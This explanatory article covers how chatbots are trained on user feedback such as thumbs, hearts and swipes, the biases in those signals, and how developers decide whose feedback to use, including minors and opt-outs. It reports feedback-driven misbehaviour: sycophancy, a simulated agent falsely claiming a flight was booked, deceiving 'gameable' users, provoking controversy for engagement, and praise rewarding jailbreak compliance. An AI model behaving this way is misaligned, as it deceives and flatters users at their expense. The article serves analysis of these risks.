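# Training Chatbots on Feedback from Selected Users: Methods and Effects on Behaviour

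## What it means to train a chatbot on user feedback

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. After this first stage, called pre-training, the model can continue a passage but has no settled way of answering a question. Post-training covers all the later training meant to shape how it answers. This requires someone to judge which answers are good, and developers have mostly paid workers called annotators to do so. In training on user feedback, at least some of these judgements come from people who use the product, through their thumbs-ups, emoji reactions, requests for a new reply and choices between two replies.

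Engineers call the chatbot model being trained the "policy", meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a conversation. Training shifts those probabilities. A thumbs-up can therefore affect the model only by helping to make some kinds of reply more likely and others less likely for anyone who later has a similar conversation.

### From a click to the next version

When a user gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up, the model does not change immediately. Developers collect feedback and retrain the model in batches. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes a public demonstration chatbot from Meta, calls this "continual learning" and explains in a footnote that the model does not update online.

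Tapping thumbs-up on a reply immediately adds a record to a log. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, used a similar signal, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Each training example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a 1 or a 0 to show whether the user had given it a heart. The record therefore includes anything users said about themselves in those turns, as well as their approval of the reply.

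A user's feedback may never reach the model, because the developer first decides whose data is eligible. The BlenderBot 3 researchers took conversations only from adults in the United States who had agreed to share them. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports that ChatGPT's setting to allow training on chats is on by default for consumers and off for business and education customers. Developers can also drop people whose feedback looks unreliable. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a model on some of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot users, checked it against the rest, and removed users whose ratings disagreed with its predictions too often.

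Each tap that is kept becomes a label that marks a single reply as good without identifying a worse one. Preference data, the traditional input for this kind of training, instead records which of two or more replies to the same conversation a person preferred. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred reply need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Replies without a heart also need a label, and Han and colleagues coded them all as 0. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so a 0 usually meant that the reader had done nothing. To give the rare hearts enough weight, the team oversampled them until they made up 10% of the one million training examples.

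Because these signals are so sparse, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Han and colleagues built theirs to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. A reward model can score any reply, even one no user has seen, so each user's tap slightly influences a general prediction of what people like. Xu and colleagues compared this method with training directly on user feedback. Training a smaller BlenderBot directly on users' thumbs ratings raised the share of replies that scored as good from 83.3% to 85.1%, while labelling the whole log with a reward model built from those ratings raised it to 89.5%. The replies were scored by a reward model, which somewhat favours the second method, but a separate comparison with replies written by experts also supported it.

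Next, the policy writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training update makes replies like the highest-scoring ones more probable. At Meta, the heart score was one of three. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models trained on annotators' judgements. A KL penalty limited how far each round of training could move the policy from the model it started from.

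Before release, the developer runs an A/B test, assigning users at random to the old version or a new one. OpenAI has described doing this with a small number of ChatGPT users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Meta's test gave each version at least a million prompts. The version trained most strongly to earn heart reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline, an increase from about 10 per 10,000 messages to about 13. Because Meta used hearts in both training and testing, this result shows that the training increased hearts but not whether that was a good goal.

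The winning model is released to all users, whose taps on its replies provide new on-policy data, meaning feedback on the outputs of the model in training or a close relative of it. Lambert considers such data especially valuable because models differ in their habits, and judgements about one model's replies transfer imperfectly to another's. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) names two ways to get it: deploying and retraining the model repeatedly, or training it against simulated users. A company with a popular product can do the first at almost no extra cost. However, users can only rate what the current model writes, so each round of training gets the most feedback on whatever the previous round made common.

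### Annotators and users

In the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI hired hundreds of people to write example answers, rate the chatbot's replies and correct its mistakes. The Seattle Times reported in *The secret ingredient of ChatGPT is human advice* that American workers doing this kind of work earned roughly $15 to $30 an hour and could spend 20 minutes on one prompt and its response. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000. User feedback, by contrast, costs the developer nothing. Williams and colleagues add that satisfied users are good for business and that their feedback could help developers tailor replies to each person.

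Apart from being paid, annotators differ from users in that they judge replies by somebody else's standard. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) described how hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they believe the user wanted, and then rate and criticise candidate replies. Their instructions are to mark down sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the user's expense) and replies in which the chatbot poses as a human being. Users have no such instructions and may well enjoy the flattery. But users know what they wanted, whereas contractors have to guess, sometimes with the help of a "user memories summary" above the prompt.

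*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much users' feedback helps models fix a reply. It took real conversations in which users had complained about or corrected a reply, and had models revise the reply with and without that feedback. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a smaller model in 53% and 26%. A strong language model then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

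I would not lean hard on the exact figures.

For real conversations, human verdicts on whether an error had been fixed agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on a parallel set of conversations in which the researchers had planted the errors, and the complaint helped both models there too. The judge was also a machine, so the result applies to human annotators only by analogy.

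Some user feedback applies only to the person who gives it. In the same study, a model judged that 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan, her objection helps the chatbot answer her but is of little use in answering other people who ask for a pasta recipe.

Users and annotators also disagree. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) re-judge replies that BlenderBot users had already rated. The crowdworkers called 89.7% of the liked replies good, against 82.5% of replies with no feedback, so a user's thumbs-up gave some indication of how they would judge a reply. But they also called good 53.2% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% accuracy, against 80.7% for one trained on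 users' thumbs ratings, and it used about a quarter as many labels. However, crowdworkers also labelled the test data, so this result doesn't clearly show that their labels are better for training.

Paying raters does not guarantee that they will rate carefully. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, in International Business Times, reported contractors' accounts of colleagues who were fired for letting AI do the rating. It also reported that one worker at several firms admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

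The most important difference for the rest of the subject is probably that users judge replies to their own prompts. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, given the risk of sycophancy. With user feedback, the author of the prompt is always the judge. Because each rating is attached to the rater's own conversation, training can teach the model to link signs of who is speaking to the kind of reply that such a person rewards.

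### From research chatbots to commercial ones

The idea predates ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated how satisfied its partner was during a conversation. If the estimate was above a threshold, the chatbot saved the partner's next message as an example to imitate. If it was below, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and saved the answer. It was periodically retrained on both kinds of data. When the chatbot had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates, adding this data to 20,000 ordinary training examples raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. The users were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, so the study only approximated a real deployment.

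BlenderBot 3, which Meta put online in August 2022, collected feedback from members of the public. Participants who agreed to share their data produced over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the portion that Xu and colleagues analysed, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and around 30% of participants were hostile, either testing the chatbot's limits or sending it abuse. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the replies from the retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, as good, up from 85.3%. The model was trained on crowdworkers' labels as well as users' ratings, so the improvement can't be attributed to user feedback alone.

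By 2025, companies were training commercial chatbots on user feedback at very large scale. OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) says the company teaches its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its fuller account adds that the April 25 update that year introduced a reward signal based on those ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update because the model flattered users excessively. Within weeks, Meta published its work on using heart reactions as feedback.

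Some recent research has returned to Hancock's starting point, the words people type. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model towards the answer it would give after seeing the user's follow-up message, which is often better than its original answer. The method uses no reward models or preference labels. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) raises the worry that a single message may justify a change only under certain conditions, or may not justify any lasting change.

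### High-risk users and gameable users

How a loop like this affects people depends on whose feedback the developer uses and what the model learns from it. It also depends on what changes when the developer leaves out high-risk users, the people whom a bad reply is more likely to harm, such as minors or someone in a mental-health crisis.

High-risk users and gameable users are different groups, and leaving out high-risk users seems like an obvious precaution partly because people confuse the two. Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if harmful means, such as deception or validating a harmful wish, can lead that user to give positive feedback. "High-risk" describes what a reply may do to a person, whereas "gameable" describes what the person's feedback may do to the model.

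Many people are both high-risk and gameable. Someone who is fighting an addiction, has come to depend on the chatbot and gives a thumbs-up when it approves of a relapse is in danger from the reply and also teaches the model to repeat it. A seventeen-year-old in crisis who gives a thumbs-down when the chatbot humours a dangerous plan is high-risk but not gameable, at least on that occasion. People who are not vulnerable can be gameable too. Williams and colleagues simulated a chatbot that fails to book a flight but reports success, and any customer who cannot see the failure may be pleased and give a thumbs-up. They also count as gameable people who reward harmful replies on purpose, who may be in no danger themselves.

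Ratings from ordinary use suggest that users can approve of conversations that don't benefit them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It found that conversations flagged for moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of weakening the user's control over their own judgement and choices, received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the baseline. The comparison covers only conversations that users chose to rate, and it does not identify which raters were high-risk.

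A filter based on age or signs of crisis would remove the seventeen-year-old's thumbs-down and all feedback from the person with the addiction. It would keep the thumbs-up for a flight that was never booked.

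## What thumbs-up, reactions and swipes measure

If a customer gives a thumbs-up for a flight that was never booked, the developer's log contains the conversation and her click, but not why she clicked or that she has no ticket. Developers have to assume what each signal means, and their assumptions are more reliable for some signals than for others.

### Thumbs and hearts

Meta tried learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to its social chatbots, the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) write in *CharacterFlywheel* that a thumbs-up indicates a helpful or accurate reply and a thumbs-down a poor one. But people may also give a thumbs-up to say thank you or because the chatbot took their side in an argument, and a thumbs-down because a correct answer was bad news. Replika, which makes a companion chatbot and fine-tunes it on users' votes,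 acknowledges that upvotes can teach its model to agree with people too much.

Replika's users can also flag a reply as "Meaningless" or "Offensive", which makes it clearer what they objected to. The company says that in its A/B tests, weaker models tended to get more "Meaningless" flags and stronger ones fewer "Offensive" flags, but it gives no figures.

Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction as a training signal for Meta AI because hearts were easy to interpret as positive, correlated with users coming back, and were numerous enough to use despite being rare (about 0.1% of messages get one). But hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations and personal writing. Users often left one to close a chat warmly, and replies containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Refusals rarely got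 one, even when refusing was right. Users gave some hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but the reward model trained on all the hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it mainly captured positive tone.

To test whether hearts and thumbs were related to lasting satisfaction, the team looked at who was still using Meta AI between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor, and controlled for factors such as the number of prompts a person sent on day one. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies that got a heart multiplied the odds of staying by 1.08. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

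These effects are smaller than they may sound, because odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. If 20% of new users stay, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.27, which means that 21.3% stay. A rise of 10 points is also 100 times the average of 0.1%, although a newcomer who has received ten replies reaches 10% by giving one heart. In practice, the regression mostly compares people who click on their first day with people who don't.

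All three figures are correlations. People who already like the chatbot are probably more likely to give hearts and to return, and controlling for the number of prompts removes only part of that difference. So the regression doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users, let alone that it will do them more good.

### Swipes, edits and side-by-side choices

When a user swipes, the app can record the reply she passed over, its replacement, and which candidate she finally answered. Nie and colleagues list regenerating a reply among the behaviours that indicate what a user's experience was like. She may swipe because the first reply was bad, but in a role-playing story each candidate is a different next scene, and she may look at five out of curiosity before returning to the first. Developers also disagree on whether swiping is a bad sign. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback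 from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that used the retry rate to approximate engagement.

The candidate response that a user replies to is better evidence of her preferences than the swipe itself, because all the candidates respond to the same message. But a user who replies to the fourth candidate never saw a fifth, and she may have settled for the fourth because she was tired of swiping.

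Edits contain more information. If a user can rewrite the chatbot's text inside the app, the developer can compare the two versions to see what she wanted changed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) mentions work that derives feedback from such edits. An edit may correct a mistake, but it may also reflect personal taste or a change of plan. It also doesn't clearly show whether the user liked the reply as a whole, since people tend to edit text that is worth keeping and discard the rest. The developer gets no record of edits a user makes after copying a reply into her own document.

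In a side-by-side comparison, the user gives the developer preference data directly by picking one of two replies to her message. The conversation topic and her mood are the same for both replies, so they can't by themselves explain the choice, but length, layout, position on the screen and haste can. The source of the choices also matters. People visit Chatbot Arena, a public website where they rank answers from two anonymous models, to test chatbots. Liu and colleagues note that its conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to a GPT model in exchange for sharing their logs.

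Developers may lose little accuracy by training on ratings of single replies instead of comparisons. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired preferences and randomly discarded one reply from each pair, which left single replies marked 1 or 0. A reward model trained on these replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The result is weaker evidence about real clicks, because every label in that dataset came from someone comparing two final replies, while a user's thumbs-up may be about an earlier answer or the conversation as a whole.

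### Continuing, writing at length and coming back

Most users never click a feedback button, but all of them either continue the conversation or stop. Nie and colleagues recorded whether a user sent another message within ten minutes and treated this as a sign that the reply was engaging and satisfactory. That is plausible when the chatbot plays a character in a story, but it can be backwards for a tax question, since a person whose question has been answered leaves and a person who got a useless answer asks again. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) excludes silent endings from its labels where their meaning is ambiguous. It acknowledges that this introduces its own selection bias, because the remaining data cover only conversations that ended with a clearer reaction.

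Pang and colleagues' comparison of such signals is probably the most informative. They took 3.1 million replies from the BlenderBot deployment and labelled each by whether the user answered, whether her answer was long, and whether it sounded positive or joyful. They used length on the assumption that people write more when they are willing to put effort into a conversation, though they note that a long answer may be a tirade. They trained a classifier to predict each signal. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one most likely to produce the desired reaction. Crowdworkers compared that reply with the ordinary chatbot's, and a language model checked the replies for unwanted behaviour, agreeing with the researchers' own judgement more than 90% of the time.

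| Reaction the classifier aimed for | Lead over ordinary chatbot (points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Replies seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Answer of 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
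| Joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The lead is the share of comparisons that the new reply won minus the share it lost. When the chatbot aimed for any answer from the user, crowdworkers rated it no better, and it became noticeably more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking people into replying. Aiming for long answers produced the biggest lead but also made the chatbot less friendly. A signal can therefore improve replies on average while encouraging unintended behaviour.

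Aiming for joy halved the controversial replies, but the paper warns that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger at an injustice.

The chatbot was small by current standards, and picking the best of 20 replies optimizes fairly weakly for a signal. Different signals from the same conversations pushed the same chatbot in different directions, and that is the result that should carry over to larger chatbots and stronger optimization.

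Return visits are harder to link to a particular reply. A company can see that a user came back but not which earlier message brought her back, if any did. She may have found the chatbot useful, or she may have had a deadline, a notification or nobody else to talk to. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. Replika asks users during the session whether they feel happy, neutral or sad. That avoids some of the guesswork, but a person can feel sad after a conversation that helped her.

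### What users type next

People also judge replies in words, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or asking again. This feedback is far more common than clicks, but developers have to interpret it, usually with another language model. The prompt in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes corrections and words such as "no" and "undo" as typical of negative feedback, and "good", "yes" and moving on to the next stage as typical of positive feedback. Moving on is a reasonable sign of success in a task with stages, but in open conversation it may mean that the user has given up.

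Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations from Chatbot Arena and WildChat by hand. From the fifth turn onwards, 109 of 111 user messages contained some feedback on the previous reply. Their definition of feedback is broad and includes rephrasing a request or asking for something the reply left out. Most of the feedback they found was negative. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither, it matched the hand labels only 55.4% of the time.

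Praise was also a doubtful sign of quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. The researchers read them and found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. Many of the praised exchanges from Chatbot Arena were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. A developer who treated all praise as a sign of quality would therefore train the model to comply with such requests.

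Liu and colleagues first tried a simple way of training on this feedback, with mixed results. They encouraged replies that had earned praise and discouraged those that had drawn complaints. The score of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, barely changed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 hand-written questions. On WildBench, which uses harder requests from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on feedback from Chatbot Arena and to 24.3 after training on feedback from WildChat. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower scores, improved in most cases.

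They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised reply to address the user's complaint, and trained the small models on the rewritten versions. For comparison, they trained other copies on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. Using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench, where Mistral scored 31.8 with WildChat complaints and 56.2 without them. One explanation the paper offers is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear requests less closely.

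Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading. They argue that feedback does help models fix replies, as their revision experiments showed, but that automatic judges miss the improvement, especially when the model needed the feedback to make it. A model acting as judge recognised the corrected reply 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have made the correction unaided, but only 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed the user's feedback. This casts some doubt on Liu's scores, since GPT-4 awarded them. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of individual replies and did not train a model on them, so whether the benefit survives training is unknown. It could easily be lost, since many complaints apply only to the person who made them.

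Politeness can also make a failed attempt look successful. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated small chatbots that worked by day and trained each night on attempts judged successful. A separate model made these judgements from only the user's request and reaction. Its first version took "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise. A second version, trained with the help of a larger model, still mistook users politely giving up for success, and three of the five chatbots that relied on it collapsed. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five chatbots that relied on it stayed close to the best achievable performance for two weeks, but later declined because they had too few examples.

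Interpreting reactions more accurately could not help when the customer was mistaken. In a simulated customer-service setting, customers saw the conversation but not the company's database. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the chatbot. Across 97 two-week simulations in an online-shopping setting, chatbots with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to end up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The users were simulated and the models tiny, so the percentages won't transfer to a commercial product. But the mechanism, which is the same as in the flight example, doesn't depend on the size of the model.

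### Four biases in models that predict clicks

A reward model trained to predict clicks can pick up any pattern that goes along with them. Nie and colleagues found four such patterns in a small-scale study at Meta and judged their models of user signals unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning. They kept two of the models, one predicting a thumbs-up and the other predicting whether the user continues the chat, as extra scores when choosing training examples.

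The first problem they describe is delayed feedback. If the chatbot asks a clarifying question and then gives a good answer, users tend to give the answer a thumbs-up but leave the question unrated. Training therefore doesn't reward the question, and the model becomes more likely to give a long-winded reply than to ask what the user meant.

Ending bias arises because people often click as they are leaving, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The model therefore learns to associate pleasantries with positive feedback. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with the sycophancy OpenAI had to address in ChatGPT. It is also consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that replies containing "bye" received more hearts.

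Label ratios also differ by type of use. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 rated replies in romantic role-play get a thumbs-up, against 60 of every 100 in image generation. A model could give every role-play reply the same high score and every image reply the same low one. Given one liked and one disliked reply drawn at random from an equal mix of the two uses, it would rank the liked one higher about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. That would make it look fairly competent, even though its scores don't depend on the quality of the replies.

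Earlier turns confound feedback in a similar way. A user delighted by the third reply may click on the fourth, and a model trained on such clicks learns to detect delight in the conversation so far. When a developer uses the model to choose between several replies to the same message, that delight raises all their scores together, which doesn't help the developer choose.

Han and colleagues' heart model scored 85% on the same kind of ranking test, though some of that may come from recognising the sort of conversation in which people give hearts. That shortcut can't explain the result of a second check, in which ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that version received from real users. The model could therefore predict which chatbot would earn more hearts, but this doesn't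 show what the hearts stood for. The four biases rest on engineers' observations, for which Nie and colleagues publish no measurements.

### Who clicks

Even when the meaning of a click is clear, it describes only the person who clicked. Most of the BlenderBot users in Xu and colleagues' data never rated a reply. Research on older kinds of rating suggests that silent users differ from those who rate, which would make the data skewed as well as smaller. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes a tendency in online reviews for people with very good or very bad experiences to rate more often than people with middling ones. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) examined a customer-service chat and found that customers who left no rating had probably had worse experiences than those who did. That finding relies on a model's estimates of what the silent customers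 would have said, and the paper recommends further validation. The two patterns would distort a chatbot's data differently, and a developer can't tell from the clicks alone which one applies.

A few of the users who click can easily outweigh all the others. In a hypothetical service, 10,000 users each receive 100 replies, half of them plain and half gushing. Most of these users, 9,900, rarely give hearts and somewhat prefer plain replies, giving hearts to 0.06% of the plain ones and 0.04% of the gushing ones. The other 100 give hearts freely and strongly prefer gushing replies, giving hearts to 2% of the plain ones and 8% of the gushing ones. In total, gushing replies get 598 hearts and plain replies get 397, even though 99% of users prefer plain replies.

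| | Hearts for plain replies | Hearts for gushing replies |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 occasional raters | 297 | 198 |
| 100 frequent raters | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 397 | 598 |

The overall rate is almost exactly the one heart per thousand messages that Meta reports. One percent of the users give half of the hearts, so gushing replies receive about three hearts for every two given to plain replies, even though 99% of users favour plain ones. Oversampling the hearts, as Han and colleagues did, gives each one more weight but leaves this ratio unchanged. Counting at most one heart per person would put plain replies ahead, by roughly 317 to 278, but would add no information about the thousands of users who never gave a heart.

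## How developers choose whose feedback to use

Limiting each person to one heart, as in the example of the 100 frequent raters, changes how much each person's clicks count but not their taste. Developers have several reasons to choose whose feedback to use and how much it counts. They need some form of permission to train on people's conversations, and children can't legally give it. Some users try to teach the model to be abusive, and others click without reading. One language or popular character can dominate a service so heavily that the model would learn little about the rest. Companies also particularly want to keep some customers, such as businesses that would not sign a contract if their documents could end up in training data.

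These reasons can conflict. For example, removing account details from ratings protects users' privacy, but makes it harder for a company to notice when a single user has submitted 400 ratings.

### Consent, and ratings that override an opt-out

OpenAI can train on consumers' chats unless they turn off the setting that its *Data controls in ChatGPT* calls "Improve the model for everyone". Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. For example, if a man who has opted out spends an hour asking ChatGPT about his divorce, then gives a thumbs-up to a soup recipe in the same conversation, OpenAI may train on the discussion of his divorce as well.

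This rule means that ratings and other signals come from different groups of people. If 300 of 1,000 users have opted out, and all 1,000 chat and rate equally often, those 300 supply 30% of the rated conversations and none of the unrated ones. A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would learn from all 1,000 users, while a model trained to predict whether people carry on talking would learn mostly from the other 700. People who opt out may well discuss different things from people who don't, so the choice of signal may also affect which topics appear in the training data.

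Anthropic has similar rules for Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that from 25 September 2025 Anthropic could train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. Users previously had to opt in, so the change added people who leave the default setting in place to the pool.

Anthropic also treats ratings as a separate route into training. When a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a private mode, called Temporary Chat in ChatGPT and Incognito in Claude, and say they don't use these conversations to improve their models.

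Companies sometimes include data because it is risky. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review, for example to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. Wheeler notes that this applies even to users who have opted out. Similarly, OpenAI may train on sessions from users of Daybreak, a programme for people doing sensitive cybersecurity work, whatever their training setting, to strengthen its safeguards against misuse. A company can therefore use a dangerous conversation to train a safety system without treating the user's approval as a goal.

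Business customers get more protection. Anthropic does not train on their data by default, but according to the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?*, an employee's thumbs rating allows it to use that conversation. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the rating buttons for the whole organisation. Organisations that use OpenAI's models through its API, a service for software developers, can switch on a thumbs-down button, which gives users who click it the option to share the conversation up to that point.

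These defaults are likely to leave work done in company accounts under-represented in the training data, although many people also use personal accounts for work. For example, if an accountant checks a client's figures in her firm's account, that conversation is not normally used for training, but one about her holiday plans in her free personal account may be.

*Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all trained on consumers' chats by default, and that some gave consumers no way to opt out. Researchers at the institute compared 28 policy documents from the six companies. Companies with several products, including Google and Meta, also routinely merged chat data with information such as search queries, purchases and social media activity. The researchers found that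 all the policies lacked essential information about the companies' practices.

Even a clear policy usually covers only which data a company may use. A company with permission to train on a million ratings may use only ten thousand of them, chosen by rules it never publishes. Privacy measures also limit how it can choose. Anthropic says it removes the link between a rating and the user's account before using the rating, and does not combine the rating with the user's other conversations. This makes it harder to limit the number of ratings per person or check whether someone rates reliably, unless the company does so before removing the link.

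### Users under 18

Stanford HAI concluded that most of the six companies it compared were not taking steps to keep children's input out of training. Microsoft came closest to excluding minors, saying that it collected data from users under 18 but did not use it to build language models. Google had announced that it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in. Stanford HAI also objected that children cannot legally consent to the collection and use of their data, which makes a teenager's own opt-in questionable.

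Anthropic excludes minors from the product itself. At the time of the comparison, it required users to be at least 18 but did not require proof of age. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, it now asks users to verify their age when it detects signs that they may be under 18, and it disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. It has also begun to use information from app stores. *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with developers. If these checks miss a minor, Anthropic cannot distinguish her ratings from an adult's.

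OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT and adjusts the product for them. In August, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it would automatically move users into a teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed. Adults misclassified as under 18 can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. *Our approach to age prediction* says that OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of a user's age.

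The teen version of ChatGPT has extra safeguards against content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play, and it shows no advertisements. OpenAI's article on age prediction does not mention removing these users' conversations from training. It refers readers to the same "Improve the model for everyone" setting that adults have. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT for Teens* does not discuss training data. So OpenAI uses its system for identifying minors to decide who sees advertisements, but its help articles do not indicate that it also uses the system to decide whose feedback to train on.

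A parent who links their account to a teenager's can control the training setting. The default seems to have changed during 2026. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as off. By late October, OpenAI's revised article, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as on. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* also says it is on by default and advises parents to turn it off. Neither OpenAI article explains the difference.

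OpenAI's rule that rating a conversation makes it eligible for training has no stated exception for teenagers. A fifteen-year-old whose parent has opted her out might therefore still add a conversation to the training data by clicking thumbs-up.

A developer that excluded minors by predicted age would also exclude some adults and miss some minors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system flags 90 of them and 45 of the 900 adults. The developer would exclude 135 people, a third of them adults, and keep ten minors among the remaining 865. These errors would not be random, because the filter would partly select people by how young they seem. For example, a system that relies on topics and times of day is more likely to flag a teacher who discusses homework every afternoon, and to miss a teenager who discusses mortgages late at night.

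Excluding people in distress would be even harder, because distress comes and goes and users don't report it when they sign up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's articles on training data list no exclusion for users in a crisis. OpenAI does have specially trained reviewers assess serious concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before it notifies parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. Its article on parental controls does not connect these reviews with training, so it is unclear whether ratings from those conversations are used like any others. Anthropic says it uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data, but these might remove a medical detail without removing the user's thumbs-up rating.

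### A proposed ban on training with minors' chats

Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) propose a much stricter rule in *People-First Chatbot Bill*. Their employers, the American advocacy groups Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, published the text in January 2026 as a model for lawmakers. It has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it. When Stanford HAI published its comparison, the United States had a patchwork of state privacy laws and no federal regulation of the matter.

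The bill would forbid a chatbot provider from using a person's chat log or personal data for training if it knows, or should have known, that the person is under 18, even if a parent consents. For an adult, the provider would need "affirmative consent", which means a clear yes to a specific request on its own page, where the option to refuse is at least as prominent and takes no more steps. The provider could not infer consent from inaction or continued use, so a training setting that is on by default would not count as consent. It also could not give worse service to people who refuse.

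The phrase "should have known" matters because companies now have more ways to learn a user's age. A provider that receives the age from an app store, or predicts it from the user's conversations, would find it hard to claim it didn't know. The same wording might discourage companies from building good age predictors, although the bill's reference to what the circumstances would objectively imply is meant to prevent this.

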